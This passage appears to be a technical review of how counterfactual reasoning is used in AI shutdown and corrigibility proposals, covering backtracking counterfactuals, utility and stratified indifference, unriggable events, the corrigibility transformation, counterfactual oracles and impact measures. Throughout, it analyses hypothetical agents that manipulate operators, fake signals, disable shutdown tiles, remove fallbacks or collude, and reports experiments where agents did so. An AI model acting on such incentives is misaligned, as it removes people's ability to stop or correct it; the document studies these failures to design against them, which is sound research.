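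Backtracking suits other questions, such as what would have had to be different for an alarm to stay silent. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that historians' counterfactuals backtrack too, because historians look for plausible background conditions rather than miracles. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two readings suit different tasks, and they don't offer theirs as a replacement for Pearl's. Designers can choose whichever reading makes the agent behave well, because the compensation term is neither a forecast of an action nor a diagnosis.

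### Keeping every equation

Von Kügelgen and colleagues start from a structural causal model and add a second copy of its exogenous variables for the imagined world. They then need a rule, the backtracking conditional $P_B(u^* \mid u)$, for how plausible each imagined background $u^*$ is when the actual background is $u$. One option is to make it fall with a distance $d$ between the two:

$$P_B(u^* \mid u) \propto e^{-d(u^*,\,u)}$$

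The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep only the pairs of backgrounds in which $u$ fits what actually happened and $u^*$ makes the antecedent true, and rescale their probabilities.
2. Add up over the actual backgrounds to get a probability for each imagined one.
3. Compute the consequent from the imagined backgrounds, using the original equations.

Their example has the equations $X := U_X$, $Y := X + U_Y$ and $Z := X + Y + U_Z$. We observe $X=1$, $Y=2$ and $Z=2$, so the background values must be $U_X=1$, $U_Y=1$ and $U_Z=-1$. What would $X$ and $Z$ have been if $Y$ had been 3?

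| What changes | $X$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| The equation for $Y$ (Pearl's intervention) | 1 | 3 |
| Only $U_Y$ | 1 | 3 |
| Only $U_X$ | 2 | 4 |
| $U_X$ and $U_Y$ equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If the backtracking conditional is a bell curve around the actual values, with variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$, the expected value of $X$ is

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

This can be anything between 1 and 2, depending on which background variable we think is easier to change. De Aguas and Jullum (2026) point out in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that observational data generally won't settle the matter, because they don't show how to pair actual backgrounds with imagined ones.

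On the other hand, backtracking makes the direction of the causal arrows irrelevant. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking counterfactuals if their equations have the same solution for every background. This helps with the shutdown lamp, because we can't tell from the records whether the operators light the lamp or the lamp changes what they want. Either way, if the lamp were dark, the operators wouldn't want a stop, and leaving the fallback in place would be worth 10.

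### The two test cases

In the failed-button model, the equation for the button still holds, so the button can only have stayed up if nobody wanted to stop the agent. Nobody then fetches the bombs, and the agent finishes its work. Leaving the fallback in place is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 10 = 10$$

Removing it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent also has no reason to change people's minds, since it gets 10 whether or not they want to stop it. And it declines the bet that the button won't match people's intention, because the two match in every world it considers.

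In the coin case, suppose the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails. If we keep the arm and its equation, the button can only have stayed up if the coin landed heads. The compensation is therefore 10, so building the arm is worth 10 and watching is worth 5. The agent builds the arm, as it did on the conditional reading, and the lottery trick works again.

### The distance decides

The models so far needed no measure of distance between backgrounds, because each left only one alternative background to consider. But real buttons can stick and real arms can jam. Suppose each fault happens one time in a hundred and has its own exogenous variable. The button could now have stayed up in two ways in each case. In one case, the coin could have landed heads or the arm could have jammed. In the other, people could have been content with the agent or the button could have stuck.

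The answer depends on how we compare these changes. Designers could count the changed variables, which makes the two ways equally close. They could also borrow a rule that Lucas and Kemp developed to model human reasoning, in which each exogenous variable either keeps its actual value or is drawn afresh from its original distribution. If fresh draws are rare, the probability that the coin is what changed is about $0.5/(0.5+0.01) = 0.98$, because heads is far more likely than a jam. The following values ignore the rare occasions when something really does stick or jam:

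| Which change the rule favours | Building the arm | Leaving the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mechanical fault | 5 | 6.8 |
| Both equally | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| The likelier one (Lucas and Kemp's rule) | 9.9 | 9.95 |
| Only the coin, or what people want | 10 | 10 |

The agent behaves well if building the arm is worth no more than 5 and leaving the fallback is worth more than 9. No row meets both conditions. The smallest change has to be close to the button in the coin case but further back in the failed-button case.

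The top and bottom rows also match standard quantities. Changing only the mechanical fault gives the same numbers as the do-operator. A backtracking conditional that ignores what actually happened and uses the original probabilities gives ordinary conditional probability. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) distinguishes these cases by how much information the actual and imagined worlds share. They share every exogenous variable in Pearl's model but can share less in a backtracking model.

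*Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more principled compromise. In its example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. Pearl's method lets us suppose that Tom stood still despite the braking, but there may be no data on anyone doing that. Hao and colleagues would instead suppose that the bus slowed down gradually. They backtrack only when an intervention would create a situation too unusual to learn about from the data, and then only as far as necessary.

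Suppose that a situation counts as natural if each variable's value has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 given its direct causes. If the arm jams once in a hundred times, a jam counts as natural, so the imagined coin stays on tails and the arm is useless. If the agent builds an arm that jams only once in 10,000 times, a jam no longer counts as natural. We then have to change the coin, and the arm is worth 10, so the agent has a reason to build the arm well. For the shutdown button, reliability has the opposite effect. A button that sticks once in a hundred times leads to the bombs, while with a more reliable one we suppose that nobody wanted to press it.

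### Limiting what may change

De Aguas and Jullum separate two choices that a single distance combines. The designer first picks a scope, the set of exogenous variables that may differ in the imagined world, and then decides how plausible each change within that scope is. Halpern and Pass similarly note that one can move smoothly between allowing and forbidding backtracking by choosing which variables to hold fixed.

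The agent behaves well in both test cases if the scope lets people's wishes and faults in the arm vary but holds the coin and the button's own faults fixed. If the arm presses the button, then in the counterfactual the arm jams, the coin stays on tails, and building the arm is worth 5. If people press the button, then in the counterfactual they do not want to press it, and leaving the fallback is worth 10. But we chose this scope because it gives the right answers in these cases. A designer would need to decide in advance which of the many chance events in the agent's world to hold fixed, like the coin, and which to let vary, like people's wishes.

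A narrow scope can also make the antecedent impossible. In the example with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, allowing only $U_Z$ to vary can't make $Y$ equal 3, since $U_Z$ has no effect on $Y$. Similarly, if only people's wishes may vary and the agent builds an arm that never jams, there is no world in which the coin lands tails and the button stays up, so the compensation is undefined. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest adding an exogenous variable to each equation that can override it, so that an intervention becomes another possible background change. A solution then always exists, but the designer has to specify how large a change each override is.

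Most of this later work aims to explain the decisions of machine-learning models, and it shows how much the answer can depend on these choices. De Aguas and Jullum trained a classifier on a standard dataset to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They then took 200 people with an unfavourable prediction and computed how likely a favourable one would have been if their backgrounds had differed:

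| What may vary | Fresh draw | Draw closely tied to the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background of education | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Every background variable | 8.9% | 5.1% |

In this example, the tie between the two worlds mattered more than the scope. The paper recommends reporting results for a range of ties when there is no good reason to prefer one. A range is sensible for an explanation, but a compensation term has to be a single number.

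Other methods select the imagined background by optimisation. *Transporting the Past* summarises *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) as choosing the single most plausible background. Liu and colleagues keep a whole distribution, since the evidence often fits several actual backgrounds. They move its probability onto backgrounds that make the antecedent true, minimising the average squared distance moved, and prove that sending each actual background to its nearest permitted one achieves this. This amounts to imaging with the laws held fixed and closeness measured between backgrounds. They describe the choice of distance as a modelling decision that does not follow from keeping the laws.

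### The juror who must disregard a brawl

Armstrong approached the same problem through the trial of the man with the gang tattoo. A juror must decide whether the man is guilty of murder. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that the man took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. In the juror's causal graph, taking part in the brawl almost certainly means bad character, and bad character almost certainly means guilt. If there was no brawl, the chance that the journalist and judge would say what they said is only 1 in 1,000.

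Suppose the juror sets "brawl" to "no" with the do-operator but keeps everything seen and heard in court. The journalist's remark and the judge's reply now need another explanation. If four in five such remarks come from a plot to frame the accused, the juror should believe in a plot with probability 0.8. People rarely need to frame the guilty, so the juror acquits, which is surely not what the judge intended.

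Ordinary conditioning has the same problem. Because it cuts no causal arrows, the juror also has to explain why a man who wasn't in the brawl has the gang's tattoo. Armstrong imagines a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep, but a world that strange raises other doubts about the man's guilt.

The first objection works only because the juror keeps the observations after changing the graph. Under Pearl's full three-step procedure, the remark disappears along with the brawl that led to it, so no plot is needed to explain it.

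Armstrong's own first alternative is to use the closest world, even if the juror knows it isn't the actual one. The juror imagines that the journalist and judge never said those things and that the man has no tattoo, then weighs the rest of the evidence as usual. This resembles backtracking, which also allows the imagined world to contradict what we have observed. It requires a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong left for later. The choice of measure matters in the shutdown cases, because the closest world could be one where the coin lands the other way or one where the arm jams, depending on the measure.

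Armstrong's other alternative is for jurors who know too much. Suppose the juror is a close friend of the accused, watched him plan the brawl and has videos of it. In every nearby world, at least some of this is still true. Armstrong suggests that the juror find the model closest to their own in which they are not an expert, and reason as an ordinary juror would about an ordinary defendant. Similarly, a palaeontologist asked to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, instead of 66 million, could reason as a layperson.

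This closest-model reading needs a rule for what the non-expert doesn't know. Armstrong says that it depends on why someone is asking. For example, if a television commentator gave the wrong date for the dinosaurs, the asker may want to suppose that the commentator is reliable, in which case the fossils don't matter. He gives no method for choosing a model from a purpose, and the compensation term shows why one is needed. After the arm presses the button, a non-expert who knows about the arm but not the coin infers heads from an unpressed button, so the compensation is 10. A non-expert who knows about neither expects 5. One who knows that the coin landed tails but doesn't know about the arm expects 0, which is the only answer that makes the arm useless.

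A reader suggested giving the decision to a subagent that receives only the evidence the judge allowed. This is easier to build than a search for the closest model, but someone still has to decide which evidence to allow.

### How people read such sentences

Designers will probably write at least some of their instructions in ordinary language, so it matters whether people backtrack when they read "if the button had not been pressed". Psychologists have studied this with versions of a firing squad story, in which an officer (A) gives an order, two marksmen (B and C) shoot, and a prisoner (D) dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have died if B had not shot. If we intervene on B, the officer still gives the order, C still shoots and the prisoner dies. If we backtrack, we infer that the officer gave no order, so the prisoner lives.

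The evidence is mixed. *Back on track*, by Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, reports that in a 2005 study by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, 80% of participants said D would still have occurred without B, and 79% said A would have. Both answers fit Pearl's reading. Lance Rips and Brian Edwards found much more backtracking in *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning*, which used simple machines with the same structure. Their participants backtracked less when told to suppose that a component "had failed" than when told that it "had not operated". They also backtracked less when causes usually rather than always produced their effects. In a related study, *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, Edwards and Rips had participants explain their answers and found that participants avoided breaking links that always hold.

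Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the "not operated" test with 40 people. For a machine in which D needs both B and C, 24 participants backtracked throughout and 8 answered as Pearl's theory predicts. The researchers then suspected that the order of the questions mattered, since the earlier studies had used different orders. They gave 320 new participants one machine each. Half answered first about the cause A, then about C and the effect D, and the other half answered in reverse:

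| Order of questions | All answers fit backtracking | All answers fit an intervention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| Effect first | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Asking about the cause first more than doubled the number of participants who backtracked. About half of the participants gave answers that fitted neither theory. The researchers think people work through a machine piece by piece instead of imagining a whole consistent world. A reader who has been thinking about why people press shutdown buttons may therefore understand an instruction differently from one who has been thinking about what the agent does next.

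In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, Navarre, Quillien and colleagues later fitted four models to the same 320 people's answers. The best model combined backtracking with a tendency to stick to earlier answers, which people did about two thirds of the time. Its average prediction error on held-out conditions was 64.6, compared with 72.2 for an interventional model with the same tendency and 83.2 for guessing. The paper reanalyses one experiment with abstract machines, so it can't settle how people read real instructions.

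Navarre and colleagues suggest that people may always backtrack but often stop at a nearby hidden cause, such as a marksman ignoring the order, so that their answers look like Pearl's. This would also explain the effect of the word "failed", which suggests a fault inside the component. Similarly, "if the button had failed" would lead readers to think of a stuck contact and then of the bombs, while "if the button had not gone down" would let them suppose that nobody wanted to stop the agent.

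## Tying the reward to events the agent cannot influence

The accounts so far all concern what else would have changed if the shutdown button had stayed up. A designer can also tie the agent's reward to a different event, one whose probability the agent can't affect, so that it has nothing to gain by interfering. It is hard to find an event that the agent can't influence but that still gives people control.

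### A robot with two jobs

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a robot at a concert venue. Half of the customers are old enough to drink, and the robot can judge this correctly from a customer's looks two times out of three. At the entrance, the robot can give a customer an "18 and over" wristband, withhold it, or ask for identification, which reduces its reward by 1 unit. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the customer's age. If the robot made the wrong choice about the wristband, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1 unit. Later the robot serves drinks. It gains 1 unit for serving a customer who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving one who doesn't.

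If the robot only had the first job, it would go by appearances, since guessing loses 1/300 on average and asking loses 1. With both jobs, every wristband is also worth a drink:

| Policy at the entrance | Fines | Drinks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for those who look old enough | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Wristbands for everyone | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |

The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband. Like the shutdown button, the wristband is supposed to signal to the robot what people want, and the robot can fake that signal.

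Giving the robot a compensatory reward when it moves to the bar can fix this example by cancelling the gain from extra wristbands. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this isn't stable, since the agent would expect no gain or loss from deleting the compensatory reward. Two of their other methods change the event that the reward depends on.

### Unriggable events

An event $X$ is unriggable if its expected probability doesn't depend on the agent's policy. For every history $h$ and any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

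$$P(X \mid h, \pi) = P(X \mid h, \pi')$$

"The customer has a wristband" fails this test, and "the customer is over 18" passes it. The robot can ask for identification, which moves its estimate that the customer is over 18 to 0 or 1, but asking does not change the average of the estimates it might end up with.

The random event in Armstrong's original proposal, which determines whether the shutdown signal gets through, is unriggable too. A comment on *Double indifference is better indifference* shows why this matters. An agent builds a subagent that will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, with equal probability, and can make one paperclip from each unit. The subagent can also press a button that changes the original agent's goal from paperclips to staples. If the subagent never presses the button, the agent expects 5.5 paperclips. Now suppose it presses the button whenever it receives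 5 units or fewer. If the compensation is conditional on the button not being pressed, the agent values this plan at 8, the average of the numbers from 6 to 10. If the compensation is conditional on a press that randomly fails, the agent values the draws of 5 or fewer at their own average of 3, and the plan is worth $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 3 = 5.5$.

The commenter adds that nothing in the model causes the random failure, so conditioning on it gives the same answer as setting it with the do-operator. This is why Armstrong's version and the do-operator gave the same results in both test cases.

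### What would have happened under a default policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first method replaces a riggable event $X$ with an unriggable one, $Y$: "$X$ would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy $\pi_0$". They call this the policy counterfactual. Its probability after a history $h$ is

$$P(Y \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0)$$

where $s$ ranges over the possible starting states of the world. The agent uses everything it has observed to infer the starting state, then works out what the default policy would have led to from there. This is close to Pearl's three steps, with the starting state in place of the exogenous variables. The supposition is about the agent's own conduct, though, and leaves the button alone. The agent's actions affect how much it learns about the starting state, but not what that state was, so $Y$ is unriggable.

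For the robot, the default is to ask every customer for identification. This would be a bad policy to follow, with an expected reward of −1, but the robot only has to imagine following it. Under the default, customers would have wristbands exactly when they were old enough. The robot therefore gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, whether or not the customer actually has a wristband. Going by appearances now has an expected reward of 1/6, and giving everyone a wristband and a drink has an expected reward of 0.

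The method also works in both shutdown cases if the default is to watch the coin and leave people's fallback alone. The agent pursues $U_S$ if people would have pressed the button under the default and $U_N$ otherwise. In the coin case, nobody would have pressed, so the agent pursues $U_N$ however the coin lands, and the arm is worth 5 minus the loss from building it. In the failed-button case, people would have pressed with probability 0.4. Removing the fallback doesn't change that probability and only lowers $U_N$ from 10 to 9 when people wouldn't have pressed, so the agent leaves the fallback in place.

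The formula can give different answers under two world models that no single agent could tell apart. Suppose that people toss a coin halfway through the agent's task to decide whether to press the button. If the model stores the result of the toss in the starting state, an agent that sees them press infers that they would also have pressed under the default. If the model generates the result only when the coin lands, the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to a press under the default, whatever it has seen. The event is unriggable in both models, but only the first agent fully accounts for what people decided.

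Even with a good model, the reward depends on $Y$ and not $X$. If the manager puts a wristband on someone the robot believes to be 16, the robot still refuses to serve them. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is unsuitable if people want to use $X$ to control the agent in the real world.

### Rewarding only the cases a human checks

Under their second method, what the robot does at the bar depends on the real wristband. The method needs two unriggable events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$, which stand in for $X$ and its absence. $Y_1$ must never be more probable than $X$ would be under the policy least favourable to $X$, and $Y_0$ must meet the same condition for the absence of $X$. So once $X$ has definitely happened, $Y_0$ is impossible and only the reward attached to $Y_1$ matters. Each event must also be independent of the reward attached to it, and the agent must never be able to rule out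 both events.

In the example, the two events come from the 1% of cases in which a human checks the customer's age:

| Customer | Probability | Reward for serving a drink |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, old enough | 1/200 | 1 |
| Checked, too young | 1/200 | −1 |
| Not checked | 99/100 | 0 |

At the bar, the robot usually can't tell whether a human has checked a customer. If a customer with a wristband has been checked, they must be an adult, so serving them can only increase the robot's reward. A customer who has been checked and has no wristband must be a minor, so serving them can only reduce it. The robot therefore serves everyone with a wristband and no one else.

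At the entrance, false wristbands no longer help, because the human removes them in every case that counts and drinks in the other cases are worth nothing. The drinks are worth 1/200 on average whether the robot goes by appearances or gives everyone a wristband, so the two policies differ only in their fines. After fines, going by appearances is worth $1/200 - 1/300 = 1/600$ and giving everyone a wristband is worth 0. A perfect maximiser would therefore go by appearances, although a robot that learns by trial and error might take a long time to detect the difference.

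Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a causal counterfactual, a confusing name because the method doesn't use the do-operator. Setting "wristband" to "yes" by intervention would put wristbands on both children and adults, so wristbands would no longer indicate age. In the checked cases, which really happen, the wristband indicates age perfectly. Taylor's die also limits the reward to rare cases that the agent can't detect, but its mechanism holds the button up against people's wishes, which brings back the problem with the bombs.

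So a rare check works well if it makes the signal more accurate. This is hard to arrange for a shutdown button. The human at the venue corrects the wristband to match the customer's age, which was settled before the robot did anything. But whether people want to stop an agent depends largely on what the agent does, so there may be no fact settled in advance to check the button against. The method also fails if the robot can rule out both events. If it sees that the inspector has gone home, for example, it has no reason to care whom it serves.

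### Stratified indifference

A related method, stratified indifference, was designed for an agent whose goal people will choose. Whatever the agent does is judged by the goal people would have chosen if it had taken a default action.

Suppose people will choose between two utility functions, $u$ and $v$, with equal probability, and that the agent could force the choice. The agent also has a lottery ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can spend the money to raise the chosen function's value to 1. If the ticket loses, $u$ stays at 0 and $v$ at 0.5. If the agent leaves the choice alone, its expected utility is 0.1 when people choose $u$ and $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ when they choose $v$, for an average of 0.325.

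As with the arm in the coin case, the agent can manipulate this by forcing people to choose $u$ if the ticket wins and $v$ if it loses. Given that people choose $u$, the ticket has won and $u$ is 1. If compensation then raises the value of $v$ to the value of $u$, the agent expects 1 in every case. With fixed weights of one half on each function, it expects $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

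Write $\varnothing$ for the default action. The stratified value of an action $a$ is

$$E_s(a) = P(u \mid \varnothing)\, E_{\varnothing,u}[u; a] + P(v \mid \varnothing)\, E_{\varnothing,v}[v; a]$$

To compute $E_{\varnothing,u}$, we suppose that the agent takes the default action and people choose $u$, and we update the probabilities of everything the agent's action doesn't affect, such as the lottery. We then keep those probabilities, switch the action to $a$, and compute the expected value of $u$. Under the default action, people's choice is independent of the lottery, so the ticket wins with probability 0.1 in both terms.

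| Action | If people would have chosen $u$ | If people would have chosen $v$ | Stratified value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice alone | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Force $u$ after a win and $v$ after a loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Raise $u$ to 1 directly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The manipulation now loses utility. Among people who would have chosen $v$, a winning ticket no longer helps, because the agent spends the money on $u$.

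The last row is a real improvement. Suppose that, as a side effect, it cuts the chance that people choose $u$ to 0.1. The final statistics are then the same as for the manipulation: people choose $u$ a tenth of the time, $u$ is 1 when they do, and $v$ is 0.5 when they don't. Stratified indifference distinguishes the two because it tracks which cases changed. For people who end up with $v$, $u$ is 1 after the improvement but 0 after the manipulation.

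In the two shutdown cases, the agent behaves as it does with the policy counterfactual, so it neither builds the arm nor removes the fallback. But under both methods the agent follows what people would have wanted had it acted by default, which is a serious fault. Suppose the default is to do nothing, 10% of operators are impatient enough to switch off an idle machine, and another 80% would press the button only if the agent did something dangerous. If the agent does something dangerous and its operator presses the button, the probability that this operator is one of the impatient ones is $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$, so the agent gives shutting down a weight of only 1/9 and may well carry on.

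The button then matters to the agent only as evidence of whether the operator is patient. The agent has some reason to find this out, but no reason to keep the button working once it knows. A default in which the agent does more might reduce the problem, since people would sometimes have a reason to stop the agent even when it followed the default. It wouldn't help when the agent departs from the default in a way that alarms people, which is when they most need the button.

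### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* provides a standard for comparing these methods. It defines three conditions, which apply to an agent and its overseers together:

- Obedience: the agent, along with any subagents, shuts down with probability 1 if we set the request to "shut down" by intervention.
- Vigilance: people request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would expect to be better off if the agent stopped.
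- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves people with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level.

The paper includes the caution condition because an agent could make itself indispensable. If it ran the electricity grid and nobody else could, even vigilant people might never ask it to stop. The paper proves that if all three conditions hold, people's expected utility is at least 0.

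The next results separate what indifference provides from what a designer has to assume:

| Condition | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | To requests that people actually make, if the agent's first action always leaves shutdown possible | To any request, if some obedient policy exists |
| Vigilance | Assumed | Assumed |
| Caution | Assumed | Assumed |

The results depend heavily on both rows of assumptions. In the counterexample with the manipulated operator, vigilance fails under either method. For utility indifference, the proof also requires that both a request and the absence of one remain possible under every policy.

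An agent can satisfy the weaker kind of obedience by making sure that nobody ever makes a request. According to the paper, an agent is obedient in the stronger sense and keeps people vigilant if and only if people would still do at least as well as under a shutdown after any change in their preferences and behaviour that doesn't make them less vigilant.

The policy counterfactual and stratified indifference resist manipulation of the button better than causal indifference does, but by this standard they are worse in one respect, because they fail the simplest condition, that the agent shuts down when asked. If we impose a shutdown request on either agent, it may conclude that nobody would have made that request under the default, and keep running.

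*Human Control* also suggests maximising the agent's utility subject to all three conditions. This approach is sound but hard to use, because vigilance and caution are defined in terms of people's true utility function. As the paper acknowledges, a designer who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it directly.

### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, puts the reward out of the agent's reach by timing. The method rewards each action with the value the agent predicts if it refuses all updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them. In state $s$, the reward is

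$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta\,[i = 1]$$

where $a_0$ is the version of the action that refuses updates, $a_1$ is the version that accepts them, and $Q$ is the predicted value under the original goal. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. It receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, so nothing the action does can change the amount.

The paper argues that something like this is unavoidable. Suppose that every action has a nearly identical alternative that makes an update more likely. Then the reward must depend on the situation and the choice, not on the result, if the possibility of an update cutting an action short is never to affect what the agent chooses.

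The transformation also makes the counterfactual something that can actually happen. In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post that preceded the paper, Hudson compares it to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The agent really can refuse, so it doesn't have to imagine a world in which a reliable button fails. Conditioning on such a failure can produce very strange predictions, because the remaining probability may belong to worlds with gods or aliens. Hudson would let the agent refuse occasionally during training so that its predictions about refusal can be tested. This is an advantage over a small miracle or a do-operator. It doesn't solve the failed-button case, however, because the agent will also have learned how people respond to refusals.

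Hudson tested the method on a grid where the agent must pass a tile that requests shutdown 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs in each of two setups, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, or nearly every time a request came. Agents with the ordinary goal did so in fewer than 10% of runs, and giving them a bonus for accepting barely helped. Agents that couldn't refuse disabled the tile beforehand in 63% and 80% of runs. In a second experiment, where agents collected fruit, a large bonus for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful. But agents with that bonus often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for fruit that would get them updated.

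The transformation does best on obedience. An agent with the transformed goal has no reason to refuse a request from a channel its designers have named, or to give up anything to prevent one. This result about incentives does not quite guarantee that requests will work. According to the paper, the agent is indifferent to blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers must ensure that it loses at least a little by disrupting the channels. An agent might also destroy a channel as a side effect of useful work.

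The proof also relies on causal decision theory. A reader of the forum post objected that language models can follow other decision theories, and that training shapes a whole policy rather than single decisions. Hudson replied that training will probably select against the other theories, and that developers could train for causal decision theory directly, but worried that this wouldn't be robust.

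The method does nothing to ensure vigilance. The transformed goal ranks actions by their value under the original goal, so in the counterexample from *Human Control* the system still manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever request the operator makes. The method does not ensure caution either, and the paper concedes that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can request an update.

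Hudson answers that the original goal can take care of both conditions, for instance by including a reward for keeping people informed. This is a reasonable division of labour, but people need to shut an agent down mainly when its original goal is wrong, and a goal that is wrong in other ways may be wrong about these conditions too.

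## Other safety proposals that compare with what would have happened

The compensation term is not the only part of AI safety that depends on a counterfactual. Four other proposals each suppose something contrary to fact, and their authors read the supposition in different ways:

| Proposal | Supposition | Reading its authors chose |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Nobody reads the system's answer | Conditional probability, given a random event that hides the answer |
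| Impact measure | The agent does nothing | A simulation of inaction from a chosen moment |
| Counterfactual planning | The world is as a second model describes it | A causal model that the designer writes out |
| Counterfactual harm | The agent takes a default action | Pearl's three steps |

### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still do damage, because people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle and that release would give it the highest possible reward. They wanted an oracle with no reason to give that answer.

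Their design hides a small share of the answers at random. If this event, an erasure $E$, happens, nobody sees the answer $o$. An automatic system waits for the true value $F$ and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, for which the best answer is the expected value of $F$. Since only erased answers count, the oracle does best by reporting $E[F \mid E]$, the value it expects given that nobody reads the answer. A persuasive message gains it nothing, because nobody sees the message in the cases that count.

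In a small experiment, an oracle forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 with no forecast, the oracle learns to answer 6, and the company earns $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$ once people see that answer. An oracle scored on published forecasts would do best by answering 10.5, because people's belief in that forecast would make it exactly right, with the company earning $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

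The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but its forecasts are wrong about the real world, where every company earns 30% more than forecast. The error does little harm if people want to know what will happen if they don't act, as with a flood they hope to prevent. It is more serious if they want to know what will happen when they follow the advice. To find out whether a treatment works, they have to test it in the cases where the answer is erased. An automatic system must also be able to score the answers. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in 100 is erased, it learns from about one question in 100.

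Conditional probability is safe here because chance decides whether an erasure happens. If people instead chose which forecasts to read and skipped them during a crisis, an unread forecast would be a sign of a crisis, and the oracle would predict low profits. The do-operator would avoid this mistake. When erasure is random, conditional probability and the do-operator give the same result, provided the oracle can't influence the random device. If it could, it would prevent erasures, since the score $-(F-o)^2$ is never above 0.

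How people respond to a missing answer also matters, much as their response to a failed button does. If they ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first oracle's forecast may assume that they read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. Designers can enforce that rule, and the oracle can learn from real erasures whether people follow it. A reliable shutdown button rarely fails, so nobody gets a comparable chance to see what people do when it does.

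Their other design doesn't need a counterfactual. People read every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a short list, so it has little scope to send a dangerous message. Its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling, and two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer could collude.

### What "doing nothing" means

An agent sent to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned vases in its reward. Impact measures try to prevent such side effects without listing them all. They subtract a general penalty for change from the task reward $r$:

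$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing at the last step.

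In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent gets 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Suppose, for illustration, that it pays 10 whenever it makes the vase's final condition differ from the baseline:

| Baseline | Vase in the baseline | Take it off and leave it | Take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Intact | 50 | 40 |
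| Inaction from the start | Broken | 40 | 50 |
| Inaction at the last step | Broken until the rescue, then intact | 40 | 30 |

If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken, so a rescued vase counts as an impact. The agent collects its reward of 50 and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. With the last-step baseline, the agent is penalized once for the rescue. From then on, doing nothing would leave the vase intact, so putting it back would incur a second penalty. In their experiments, most of the penalties based on inaction from the start led to offsetting, and none of those based on the last step did.

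The starting state also works well as a baseline for the vase, but it fails when other people change things. In a second environment, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Two of the three kinds of penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would irreversibly change the starting state. The two inaction baselines avoid this problem because the customer eats the sushi in them too.

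The last-step baseline has a different weakness, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to open its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A simulation predicts the breakage, so the agent is penalized for it when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, because that is what doing nothing would now lead to, and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase should be intact, so the agent closes the door. The paper therefore recommends inaction from the start, the baseline that had caused offsetting two years earlier.

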